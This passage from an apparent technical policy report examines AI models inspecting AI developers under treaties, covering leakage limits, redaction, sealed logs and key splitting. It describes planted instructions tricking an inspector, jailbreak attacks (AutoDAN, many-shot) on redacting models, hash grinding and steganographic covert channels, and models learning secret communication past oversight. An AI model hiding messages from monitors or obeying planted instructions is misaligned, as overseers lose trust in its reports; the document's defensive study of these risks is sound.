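4. The inspector lists, searches and reads files, then answers true, false, unsure or error. Its reasons go into an encrypted log.
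5. The verifier uses the answer to choose its next question. When it has asked enough, it writes a verdict in prose and sums it up in one word.

The verifier's prose can't leak anything beyond the answers, because the verifier never sees the code. When Rowstron tested the system on his own paper and software, the verifier used eight answers, with a total capacity of 16 bits, to write a paragraph confirming five parts of the design. In an earlier run, it had correctly reported that the core of the system was there but the limits on the number of questions were missing. Rowstron had described those limits in his draft but hadn't yet programmed them.

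The drawback is that the verifier fills gaps by guessing. In the same paragraph, it noted that the inspector hadn't found a data structure called "Ticket" and attributed this to "code refactoring or naming variations", though it had no way to tell whether that was the reason.

Rowstron then ran the system on 21 public code repositories that accompany computer science papers, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. As a control, he repeated the inspections with a paper chosen at random from the other repositories.

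| Question | With the right paper | With a wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 21 no |
| Is there good evidence that the code produced the results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |
| Is the code complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 6 answers changed |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 4 answers changed |
| Is the cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 8 answers changed |

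The system did well on the first two questions. It rejected every wrong paper, and Rowstron judged its five unexpected answers to be correct. One repository lacked the Linux kernel changes that its paper described. Another "no" was less clear-cut, because the paper pointed readers to a different branch of the code for reproducing its results. The inspector was right about the files it had, but "cannot determine" might have been a fairer verdict on the research.

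The last three questions don't mention the paper, so the second run was in effect a repeat, and a reliable inspector would have given the same answers. Of the 63 answers to those questions, 18 (29 per cent) changed. Rowstron's figure of less than 20 per cent counts all 105 answers. He found that the changed answers were mostly borderline cases. On cryptography, though, five of the eight changes went from a plain "no" to a plain "yes" or the reverse, and an agency that saw only one run could not tell how unstable the answer was.

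Rowstron also gave a coding tool, Gemini CLI, full access to the same material, and it disputed 11 of the original verdicts. The inspection had found the code in one repository complete, but the tool found empty source files there. In three others, the tool agreed with the one-word answer but not with the reasons. In one of these, the verifier had wrongly given the project's main language as Python. Three times, the system answered "no" to the cryptography question where the tool found no cryptography to assess. The verifier's list of permitted answers included "not applicable", but the inspector's did not.

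He concludes that readers should study the detailed verdict and not rely on the final single word. An agency that receives one verdict a quarter can't do this because it has nothing else to read, but one that receives thirty or forty narrow answers can at least see which of them led to the conclusion. He also suggests asking the verifier for probabilities instead of one word. This would require nothing more from the inspected party, since the verifier would calculate them from answers it already has.

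Narrow answers can also leak information. The 21 inspections used between 23 and 54 questions each, and seven used more than 40. The longest could have leaked 108 bits, five times the capacity of the full schema above. A developer might prefer the schema because it can leak less and because the developer can read every field before the inspection starts, whereas the verifier makes up its questions during the inspection. Rowstron mentions that the inspected party could approve each question first.

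Each inspection took between 20 and 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model, so speed would not be an obstacle to quarterly inspections. But the experiment leaves a lot untested. Rowstron's computer lacked the necessary hardware, so he simulated the enclave and its attestation. The model ran on Google's servers, which therefore received parts of the code. He did not check every statement by hand, and the tool he used as a check also ran on Gemini and could see the original verdicts, so the two may share mistakes. The repositories were public, and the model may have seen some of them in training. Nobody had tried to hide anything in them, as a developer breaking a treaty would.

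### The economics of coarse certificates

Economists have long asked why organisations that measure quality in detail so often report only that something passed. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) found that a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard.

For example, suppose that goods are worth between 0 and 1 to buyers, with all values equally likely, and that only the seller knows a good's value. If the certifier gives the same certificate to every seller who pays, and all of them do, a certified good sells for the average value, 0.5. Buyers can assume that a good without a certificate is worthless, so the certifier can charge every seller nearly 0.5. If it instead published exact values for a flat fee $F$, only sellers whose goods were worth at least $2F$ would pay, because the rest would do better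 selling uncertified goods at their average value, $F$. The most profitable fee would be 0.25. Only half the sellers would pay it, so the certifier would earn an average of 0.125 per seller, a quarter of what it earns from the uninformative certificate.

This argument assumes that the certifier wants profit and charges a flat fee. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier that can charge more for better grades can earn just as much while revealing everything. Neither assumption fits an agency that inspects a rival state's developer, since the agency isn't selling certificates. Both could fit a private auditor that developers pay a fixed fee, so a regulator should be suspicious if such an auditor argues for a very short list of answers. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

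Another difference is that Lizzeri's sellers can't change the quality of their goods, whereas a developer chooses whether to follow the rule. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that certifiers must reveal information to influence such choices. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, found that a certifier leads sellers to improve quality, but by less than full information would. This is a reason to include severity in the schema. If a breach of one day and a breach of ninety days are both reported only as a "violation", a developer that discovers a breach has little reason to stop it before the quarter ends.

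Coarse grades can also serve the public. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) study a certifier that wants only to inform people but can't force sellers to apply. Applying takes time and trouble, so with exact grades, sellers of middling quality stay away because a mediocre published score isn't worth the effort. A plain "pass" groups them with better sellers, so more of them apply, and the public learns something about goods it would otherwise know little about.

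With the same range of quality from 0 to 1, the average squared error in the public's estimate is $\tfrac{2}{3}c^3$ under exact grading and $\tfrac{1}{48}$ under the best pass-fail scheme, which sets the pass mark at 0.5. Pass-fail is therefore more informative once $c$ exceeds about 0.31. An "honours" scheme, which gives exact scores only to the best and a plain pass to those in the middle, does better still in this example. For a cost of 0.4, the results are:

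| Scheme | Sellers who apply | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grades | 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass or fail | 50% | 0.021 |
| Honours (pass at 0.4, exact scores from 0.8) | 60% | 0.011 |

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that the best scheme is always either pass-fail or honours, depending on how quality varies and what applying costs. Of the 174 voluntary environmental labels they looked at in OECD countries, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels gave finely divided or exact grades. This fits their theory, since a government that can compel firms to take part doesn't have to attract them.

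Coarse answers can also encourage participation in inspections, though for a different reason. In their model, coarse grades attract sellers by hiding mediocrity, while the cost of applying stays the same. For a developer, the main risk is that its secrets leak, and a shorter list of permitted answers directly reduces that risk. States can refuse to sign a treaty and companies can refuse a voluntary audit, so an agency may learn more from bare verdicts on ten developers than from full reports on the two that would accept them.

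Other assumptions in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model fit AI inspections less well. Their certifier measures quality perfectly, unlike an AI inspector. Their public also wants a good estimate of everybody's quality, but the agency mostly wants to find the few developers that break the rule, and those are the least likely to volunteer. Refusing an inspection might then look like an admission. Stahl and Strausz (2017) find that a missing certificate suggests poor quality when sellers choose whether to seek certification, but that buyers learn nothing from its absence when the choice is theirs. Inferring guilt from a refused AI inspection is risky, because a developer may refuse only to protect its secrets, much as Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had no weapons to hide. A short list of permitted answers limits what an inspection can reveal, which makes secrecy a weaker excuse and a refusal more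 informative.

A regulator with the legal power to inspect doesn't need to persuade anyone to take part, so it could insist on the clause, severity and pointer fields from the start. Rival states might have to begin with the bare verdict and add fields as they gain confidence in the inspector. The protocol in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* would allow this. It requires both parties to sign again for every change of scope, so neither could lengthen the list on its own.

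## Can a written report be made safe to release?

Agreed fields can't cover everything, so an agency may still want a report in ordinary language. The parties could let the inspector write one and then redact it by removing or rewriting parts before release. People have long redacted court filings and intelligence files by hand, and language models can now do some of this work.

### Who should do the redacting?

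The developer knows best which details are secret and what a competitor could infer from them, but it also has a motive to remove evidence against itself. In the invented case, it could delete "from 4 to 13 May" by arguing that the dates give clues to the length of the training run. That is true, but without the dates the agency can't tell a ten-day breach from a ninety-day one.

Two rules would limit this kind of abuse. The developer may delete words but not add or change any, and every deletion must leave a visible mark. A short program in the enclave can enforce both rules by comparing the original and edited reports, though it can't judge whether a deletion was justified.

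An agency official who did the redacting would have to read and remember the full report, and redaction is supposed to prevent exactly that.

A neutral reviewer has less reason to favour either side. But both sides have to trust the reviewer, who must know enough about AI training to see what a competitor would infer from the report. A dishonest reviewer could also leak secrets through the choice of deletions. If a report has twenty sentences and the reviewer may delete any of them, there are $2^{20}$ possible patterns of deletions, so the pattern can carry 20 bits, about as much as the full schema with its pointer to a file.

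### How deletions give secrets away

Suppose a hurried editor redacts the passage from the invented case like this:

> An edit to a shared function deleted the step that removes chain of thought from transcripts, so from 4 to 13 May [removed] received full transcripts. The other eleven graders received only final answers. The affected run trained the [removed] of two [removed] models, and [removed] per cent of its tasks were [removed]. The coding grader's score made up [removed] of the reward, and unit tests made up the other 0.7.

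The editor has deleted six details, and a reader can quickly restore two of them. The missing weight must be 0.3, because the two weights add up to 1. The missing grader is probably the coding grader, since the last sentence discusses its score for no other apparent reason. The words "of two" also reveal that the developer has a second model. A more careful editor would catch all three leaks, but would miss an inference that depends on something only the rival knows.

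A report can also reveal information that it leaves out. In an example from *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks an AI agent to return her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and Bob's if he doesn't. She is allowed to see either salary, but the one she gets can tell her whether Charlie earns above that amount.

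Redaction can also reveal information. If the developer removes a sentence about model sizes only when a second model exists, the gap confirms that one exists. The parties can avoid this by deciding beforehand which subjects to leave out of every report, whether or not there is anything to hide. Black bars should also have a standard length, because a bar's length helps a reader guess the word under it.

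Some redactions fail for purely technical reasons. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, once Donald Trump's campaign chairman, filed a court document with black bars over the confidential parts. The text was still in the file, and journalists recovered it by copying and pasting. In 2023, someone used a marker pen to black out figures in Sony documents for a US court case about Microsoft's purchase of a games company. Some were still legible in the scans, including the development costs of major games. An enclave can prevent such failures by releasing a new plain-text file that never contained the deleted words.

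At secure research data centres, where researchers analyse confidential records such as tax or hospital data, staff also check each table before a researcher may take it away. They can apply numerical rules, such as a minimum count for each cell. It is hard to imagine a similar rule for whether a sentence about a shared function reveals a reward design. Human checkers also can't see information covertly encoded in the text.

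### An outside reviewer who sees the secrets

In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact METR's own report. METR has also reviewed redactions in reports that a developer wrote about itself, which is closer to what a neutral reviewer would do in an inspection.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic drafted a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff received the report with and without redactions, an internal critique of it, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence about the model's ability to act autonomously. They also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. METR published the list but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

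Anthropic asked for public comment on the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, the balance between its own interests and the public's, and whether METR's disagreements depended on anything removed. The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that all of this was either commercially sensitive or open to misuse, and judged the balance reasonable. It also confirmed that every deletion was marked in the public text.

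METR asked for one change, which was for Anthropic to summarize its redacted grounds for ruling out a dramatic jump in capability between earlier models and these two. The final version disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms), but did not give the number. METR considered these redactions the only ones that mattered to its assessment, and it could not directly verify the estimates.

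One exchange closely resembles the invented case. Anthropic at first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. No redaction had hidden the mistake, so a reviewer who only compared the redacted and unredacted texts would have approved the deletions and missed it.

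The next reviews show the same limitation. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, covers five redactions. METR would have changed the label on one of them from "public safety reasons" to "public safety and operational security reasons", and thought that part of another passage could be made public with little downside. It agreed with the other redactions, and the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions. However, Anthropic also gave METR information in private correspondence, and METR did not assess whether that information should have been public. In one case, Anthropic privately gave a good explanation for why the new model had become more willing to help with safety research, and METR dropped its objection on this point, but the published review does not include the explanation.

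Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had no marked redactions to assess, but it found that the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, mainly a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had written that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job. Five had at first given answers suggesting that it did, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the public statement was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

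These arrangements gave the inspected party a lot of power. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, although it neither did so nor redacted anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had better terms because no company could block it. But a company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. A reviewer for two rival states would need guaranteed access and independent funding to avoid this pressure.

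The hardest case so far came in November 2026, after METR staff had spent about eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

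This time Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR said in a statement, reposted in German by uncutnews.ch in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that it could publish its overall conclusions freely. Some deletions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed, so METR added a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss. It conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the deletions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need in order to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

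Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that other developers could learn from them how to go faster.

Both sides have a point, and an AI inspection could run into the same problem. Redaction works well when the secrets are incidental to the finding, as in the sabotage reports. But if the secret is the evidence, an editor can protect it only by removing the explanation, and the reader has to trust the reviewer's conclusion. In that case, an enumerated verdict might serve the agency just as well.

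A neutral reviewer can still help by comparing the full and redacted reports. The reviewer could then send the agency one of three answers: nothing important was removed, something important was removed with good reason, or something important was removed without good reason. This would add very little leakage, at most 1.6 bits.

### Letting a model redact

A language model inside the enclave could do the redacting without any person seeing the secrets. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built and tested such a system, starting from the kind of arrangement Shumailov and colleagues had proposed. In one of their tasks, a model reads a private document and answers other people's questions about it without disclosing items the owner has marked as sensitive. For example, if the document is about the kingdoms of early England and the owner has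 marked "Mercia" and "Tyne" as sensitive, the model may answer that the Vikings conquered them in the ninth century, but it may not name them.

The first layer of protection is training. Duddu and He adjust the model so that it resists disclosure even when an adversary interferes with its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In simplified notation, the training minimises

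$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} -\log\big(1-P_\theta(\text{secret}\mid x,q;\,h+\delta)\big)\Big] \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\theta_0})\big]$$

Here $x$ is the document, $q$ the question and $h$ the activations. The adversary adds a disturbance $\delta$, of size at most $\epsilon$, that makes disclosure as likely as possible. The first term grows as the disturbed model becomes more likely to reveal a secret, so training pushes that probability down. The second term measures how far the model has moved from the original, $\theta_0$, and preserves its other abilities. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

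This training mainly prevents the model from repeating secrets word for word. A second model therefore checks every answer for leaks, including paraphrases. If it finds a leak, a third model rewrites the answer to remove the secret while keeping the information the questioner asked for.

Duddu and He tested three small open models with ordinary questions, adversarial questions, and indirect questions that asked the model to describe a secret or spell it out. They generated the adversarial questions with two established attacks: AutoDAN, which searches automatically for wording that gets past a model's defences, and many-shot prompting, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. The table shows the share of answers that leaked a secret, word for word or in paraphrase, as a range across the three models.

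| Type of question | No protection | After training | With monitoring and rewriting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0–2% | 6–12% | 0–2% |
| Adversarial | 59–100% | 12–21% | 1–3% |
| Indirect | 49–66% | 19–34% | 2–5% |

The full system greatly reduced leakage, and in two other tasks it also kept the rate to 5 per cent or less. The middle column shows that training made leaks in response to ordinary questions more common. In a task that involved searching a private database, training raised one model's leakage on indirect questions from 67 to 89 per cent. The monitor and the rewriting then brought it down to 5 per cent.

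The protected models remained useful for most purposes. On the document task, a score for overlap with the correct answers (from 0 to 100) fell by 0.9 to 1.7 points. On a task of finding what several private lists had in common, one model's score fell from 78 to 64. Accuracy on general-knowledge and common-sense questions fell by 0.6 to 5.3 points.

There are two reasons to expect worse results in an AI inspection. First, the secrets in these tests were names and similar items that a standard tool could pick out, and the system had them in advance. A reward design is spread over many sentences, and nobody can list every phrase that would help a competitor reconstruct it. Second, the judge that counted paraphrased leaks was a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model as the monitor, so it would probably miss many of the same leaks. On the task with private lists, it reported the same leakage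 as a simple search for the literal words, so either there were no paraphrased leaks or the judge missed them.

### A low leakage rate is not a limit

Duddu and He describe their guarantees as empirical. They know how often the system leaked under the attacks they tried, whereas an output filter limits what any attack can extract. The difference matters most when an adversary can keep trying. If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in forty questions is

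$$1-0.97^{40} \approx 70\%$$

Karthikeyan and colleagues, at J.P. Morgan, argue that in regulated industries any success rate above zero is unacceptable. Their system leaves the privacy decision to ordinary code and cryptography. When an AI agent fetches a confidential item, the code encrypts it so that only an authorised person can read it, whatever the agent intended. They report that their agents reasoned correctly in at least 84 per cent of 914 scenarios and that privacy held in all of them, including those where an agent made a mistake.

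This works because each item comes with a rule about who may read it. By default, people may read a result only if they are entitled to see every item that went into it. That would have kept Alice from learning anything about Charlie, but it would also block every inspection report, even a one-word verdict, because the agency isn't entitled to see any of the developer's records. Karthikeyan and colleagues allow exceptions for approved tools that calculate a fixed function, such as an industry-wide average. An enumerated verdict behind an output filter would be much like one of these exceptions, although a language model chooses the answer. A free-text report can't qualify because nobody can specify beforehand what it may contain.

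A developer could reasonably accept average-case protection for details it would merely prefer to keep private. But a leakage rate of 3 per cent is too high for the few secrets that would do serious damage if they leaked, when a hostile agency asks the questions.

### Rewriting to remove hidden messages

Rewriting also helps against covert encoding, since a message hidden in the choice of words may not survive when another model chooses different ones. *StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tested this on 104 model-written answers with a message hidden in their wording. Rewriting every answer prevented the receiver from recovering the complete message in 103 cases. Rewriting only the answers flagged by a detector, which was set to raise few false alarms, prevented it in one case.

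A more sensitive detector gave better protection, but it also led the software to alter 35 of 104 answers that contained no message. These results favour rewriting every report instead of relying on a detector. However, this would change honest reports too. "From 4 to 13 May" might become "in early May", or "found no evidence of tampering" might become "found that no tampering occurred". In an inspection, somebody would have to check that the new text still means the same.

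The figure of 103 out of 104 counts complete messages, but a fragment may be enough to leak a small secret. The researchers also chose the experiment's hiding methods beforehand. Dimgba and Williams cite 2025 work by Mathew and colleagues in which models learned to communicate secretly, and oversight and paraphrasing did not consistently stop them.

A more basic limitation of rewriting is that it is meant to preserve meaning, so it also preserves any message hidden in the choice of facts. An inspector could mention the unit tests to signal that a larger model exists, and a faithful paraphrase would mention them too. A rival that had compromised the rewriting model could also send its own messages through the model's choice of words.

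The parties can take rewriting furthest by having the inspector fill in the fields of a schema, which ordinary code then turns into standard sentences. "Violation, 3, 2, 4" might become a readable paragraph about a failed removal step. However long the paragraph is, it can leak no more than the 8 bits in the fields, but it also gives readers no information beyond them.

### Running the same model twice

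Another way to prevent covert encoding is to check that the inspector had no real choice of words. Cankaya's rule that nothing leaves the room unless the computers' outputs agree would provide this check for a report, if the computers also used the same random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices).

Getting identical text is difficult in practice. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and this can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. If the computers agree on 99.9 per cent of tokens, they will agree on an entire 800-token report only about 45 per cent of the time ($0.999^{800}$), and after the first difference the rest of the text may differ too.

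A second computer can avoid this by scoring the first one's text instead of writing its own. For each token in the report, it calculates how likely the agreed model was to choose that token, given the records and the text so far. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, applies this idea to data centres. All traffic passes through a device that records fingerprints of it. The inspecting party picks outputs at random, and the inspected party has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well. The better the predictions, the less room the outputs have for hidden results of undeclared work.

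For an inspector's report, the unexplained information in a text $s$ is

$$U(s) = -\sum_t \log_2 P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})$$

where $x$ stands for everything the agreed model has read and $P$ is the probability that the second computer calculates. A token with a probability of one half adds 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 99 per cent adds 0.0145 bits. If every token in an 800-token report scored 99 per cent, the total would be 11.6 bits.

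The parties can turn this into a firm limit on what the wording can hide. A text with at most $U$ bits of unexplained information has a probability of at least $2^{-U}$. The probabilities of all texts add up to no more than 1, so there are at most $2^U$ such texts, and a choice among them carries at most $U$ bits. If the release rule allows only texts with less than 12 bits of unexplained information, a tampered computer can hide less than 12 bits in the wording. Without the rule, the limit would be about 2,000 bits under the earlier working assumption.

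The parties must also fix the random seed before the inspection, because someone who could try a thousand seeds and pick the most convenient report would gain about 10 bits. They must also rerun the inspector's private reasoning. If they checked only the final report, a tampered computer could insert reasoning that leads to a chosen report, and the report would then look entirely predictable.

The second computer needs the developer's records, so the rerun must not leak them either. The ICML proposal suggests three ways to do this. The inspected party can repeat the computation inside an enclosure that the inspecting party controls, or the inspecting party can repeat it inside an enclosure that the inspected party controls. The third option is for the inspected party to supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the computation is correct and reveals nothing else about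 it. The proposal describes an architecture and sketches a plan for a prototype, so nobody yet knows how well it would work at full scale.

Recomputation doesn't prevent open disclosure or inference. If the honest model would write that the coding grader's score makes up 0.3 of the reward, the second computer will predict that sentence exactly and approve it. The 12-bit limit applies only to what can't be predicted from the records and the agreed model.

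As with verdicts, recomputation also fails if somebody compromised the model before the parties agreed on it. The parties could bring in a second model from another developer, but the two models won't write the same report. Their reports can match only on individual facts, such as which clause the developer broke and for how long, and the parties could put those facts in a schema to begin with.

### Cost and speed

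METR's first review of Anthropic's redactions took almost ten weeks, although that included assessing the report's arguments. This pace might be fast enough for one serious finding a year, but if inspections were quarterly, each review would barely finish before the next inspection began.

Human review becomes impractical if an inspector screens every job in a large data centre. If it writes a million short reports a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one, the checking takes about 83,000 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 10,000 people. All of them would see the developer's secrets, so a rival could get at those secrets by recruiting any one of them.

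Machines are faster, but they still need substantial computing time. In Duddu and He's tests, a model took between 1.9 and 3.2 seconds to answer a question about a document. The monitor needed another 8.6 seconds, and rewriting added 29.4. If every report needed all three steps, a million a day would occupy more than 460 processors of the kind they used, or about a quarter of that number if the system handled four reports at a time. The answers in those tests were also much shorter than 800 tokens. Recomputation would at least double the computation needed for each inspection it covers, which is why the ICML proposal checks only a random sample.

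People could also check a sample. One reviewer who spends five minutes on each report can read about a hundred a day, or one in ten thousand. Sampling might reveal that the redacting model keeps making a certain kind of mistake, but by then the agency would already have the other reports with the same mistake.

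## Can the reasons be recorded but kept sealed?

The inspector can write out its full reasons without redacting them, because nobody outside the enclave has to read them yet. It encrypts the reasons and sends only the verdict. The two parties agree beforehand when somebody may unlock the reasons, for example if the developer disputes a "violation", or after five years, when the developer's reward design is no longer worth stealing.

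Sealed reasons are useful only if nobody can rewrite them afterwards. The enclave can ensure this by sending a hash along with the verdict:

$$c = \mathcal{H}(\text{reasons} \,\|\, r)$$

Here $\|$ means joining the two items end to end, and $r$ is a secret random number. Anyone who later receives the reasons and $r$ can repeat the calculation, and if a single word has changed, the result will differ from $c$. If the hash left out $r$, a rival could hash some likely reasons and see which one matched.

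However, the hash is also an output, and at 256 bits it is much longer than the verdict. A corrupt inspector that knew $r$ could try about a million wordings of its reasons until the first 20 bits of the hash encoded a message. Simple code outside the model's control should draw $r$ only after the inspector has finished writing, so that the inspector can't predict the hash.

### A signed record of everything the inspector read

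The inspection system that Rowstron tested on public code repositories keeps a log of this kind. It starts with $H_0$, a hash that covers all the developer's files and a signed ticket with the limits on the session. Each time the inspector makes a request $q_i$ and receives an answer $a_i$, both sides' computers calculate

$$H_i = \mathcal{H}(H_{i-1} \,\|\, q_i \,\|\, a_i)$$

Each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can remove a file from the record without changing every later hash. The two sides sign the running hash and check that their versions agree. If a file doesn't match the hash the developer gave at the start, the inspector stops with an error.

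Once the inspector has answered a question, the developer signs the latest hash together with the verdict, accepting that it supplied this evidence and that the inspector reached this conclusion. The inspector adds the question and its own signature to produce a public certificate for the agency. At the end of the session, the inspector compiles a full log of the questions, everything it read, its decisions and its reasons. It encrypts the log with the developer's public key and gives copies to the developer and the agency, but only the developer can open them. The developer also keeps its own record of every exchange, which Rowstron calls the evidence locker.

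Rowstron uses the log mainly to deter planted instructions. He accepts that a comment hidden in the code may trick the inspector into a clean verdict, but the inspector has to read the comment to be tricked, so the comment becomes part of a record that the developer has signed. This deterrent is weaker than it sounds, because the developer holds the only key to the evidence against it. Rowstron expects the parties to turn to legal or contractual methods if they suspect cheating, which may work for a regulator or a customer but not for a rival state.

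The order of the signatures would also cause trouble under a treaty. The developer learns the verdict before it signs, and the agency gets no certificate without that signature, so a developer could refuse to sign a "violation" verdict. It would be better for the developer to sign the evidence before it learns the verdict.

The log is also far longer than a report. When Rowstron ran the inspections with the right papers, the inspector made between 204 and 1,046 requests per repository to list, search or read files, and the log includes what those requests returned. Opening the log would reveal much of the developer's code. An inspector working between rival states should therefore seal two documents: the full log, which only the developer or a trusted arbitrator may ever read, and a report of up to 800 tokens, which the agency may receive under the agreed conditions.

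An arbitrator who opens the log will want to know whether the agreed model wrote the reasons in it. Running the model again would settle this if it produced the same text, which is hard to achieve on different chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an overview of workshop papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a possible solution by Cankaya. Most of the seemingly random variation comes from how a developer has set up its hardware and software. If the developer records that setup, someone else can reproduce the output exactly, even on different hardware. The log should therefore include the setup and the random seed.

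### Who holds the key?

If the inspector finds a violation and the agency asks for the sealed report, the developer might refuse to unlock it. The simplest remedy is to agree on a penalty beforehand. For example, the parties could treat a refusal like a missing record, which counts as a failed check in Cankaya's design.

Cankaya also wants confidential data to stay on the developer's premises, even if it is encrypted. That seems wise for sealed reasons, since a rival could store an encrypted log for decades and wait for the key to leak. The agency would keep only the hash and would lose little, because under Rowstron's arrangement it can't read its copy anyway.

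Even without a penalty, refusing to unlock a report is evidence of guilt. In the earlier example, 67 developers received a "violation" verdict, but only 18 had broken the rule. Suppose that 45 of the 49 innocent developers unlock their reports, because the inspector's mistake is obvious to anyone who reads them, while 16 of the 18 guilty ones refuse. Then 16 of the 20 refusals, or 80 per cent, come from guilty developers. But if the reports contain so many secrets that 24 innocent developers refuse instead of 4, the figure drops to 40 per cent. So the agency has a reason to keep the sealed report short.

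The alternative is to give the key to somebody else. An arbitrator could overrule a developer that refuses, but a rival would then need to bribe or hack only the arbitrator. The parties can reduce this risk by splitting the key with a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. The key is a number $s$, and simple code in the enclave picks a random slope $a$ and calculates points on a straight line, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number $p$:

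$$f(x) = s + ax \pmod p$$

The developer receives $f(1)$, the agency $f(2)$ and the arbitrator $f(3)$. Any two points determine the line and so reveal $s$, but a single point is consistent with every possible key.

| Who holds the key | Who can prevent opening | Who can open in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Developer, which already has the records |
| Agency | Agency | Agency |
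| Arbitrator | Arbitrator | Arbitrator |
| Developer and agency, with both shares required | Either of them | Only both together |
| Developer, agency and arbitrator, with any two shares enough | Any two together | Any two together |

If opening the reasons requires both the developer's and the agency's shares of the key, the developer can still refuse, so splitting the key doesn't help. The last arrangement looks best because the arbitrator can join the agency to open reasons the developer wants to hide, or join the developer to open reasons that would embarrass the agency. But an arbitrator who favors the agency could also help it open every report without telling the developer.

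A ledger can prevent sealed records from being opened in secret. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) presents CORDE, a system for AI services that run in enclaves but sometimes have to disclose a user's data. Before any data leaves, the enclave sends a declaration to a ledger in a separate enclave, stating whose data it is, what it contains and who will receive it. The data leaves only after the ledger confirms it has stored the declaration. Each copy of the service is tied to one ledger, so an operator can't keep two ledgers and show different people different records. The keys to stored conversations never leave the enclave.

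Sealed reasons could work much the same way. The enclave would keep the key and unlock a report only when two of the three parties asked for it and the ledger had recorded their request. The ledger entry should identify the report by number, since describing its contents could leak information.

The parties could also divide the reasons among several reviewers. *TRUST* (2025) proposes splitting a model's chain of thought into segments and sending them to separate auditors, who may be people, language models or ordinary programs, so that no auditor sees enough to reconstruct the whole. In the invented case, twelve reviewers could each read the reasoning about one grader. None would learn the full reward design unless they shared what they had read. But the reviewer of the coding grader might still learn its weight, and all twelve could miss an error in how the inspector combined the parts.

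### Appeals inside the enclave

A developer that thinks the inspector made a mistake may be able to prove it without revealing anything to the agency. Rinberg's *Auditor in a box* (2026), the post about an enclave prototype discussed earlier, allows two kinds of evidence. The accused party can submit a minimal correction to the data, such as fixing a typo that set off the alarm, and the model checks whether the alarm goes away. Or it can propose a second question whose answer would explain the alarm. For instance, if the alarm was about a public figure, the second question might establish that the name belongs to an internal product. Both parties sign the prompts for these tests, so neither can use an appeal to leak data or widen the inspection.

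In the invented case, the developer might say that a later step removes the chain of thought before the coding grader reads the transcript. It could propose the question, "Does any later step remove the chain of thought before a grader receives it?" If the inspector finds such a step and confirms from the logs that it ran, the verdict changes to "compliant" and the report stays sealed.

To make this argument, the developer has to know what the inspector thought it had found. Rowstron's choice to encrypt the log for the developer lets the developer read the reasons and prepare its appeal while the agency still knows only the verdict.

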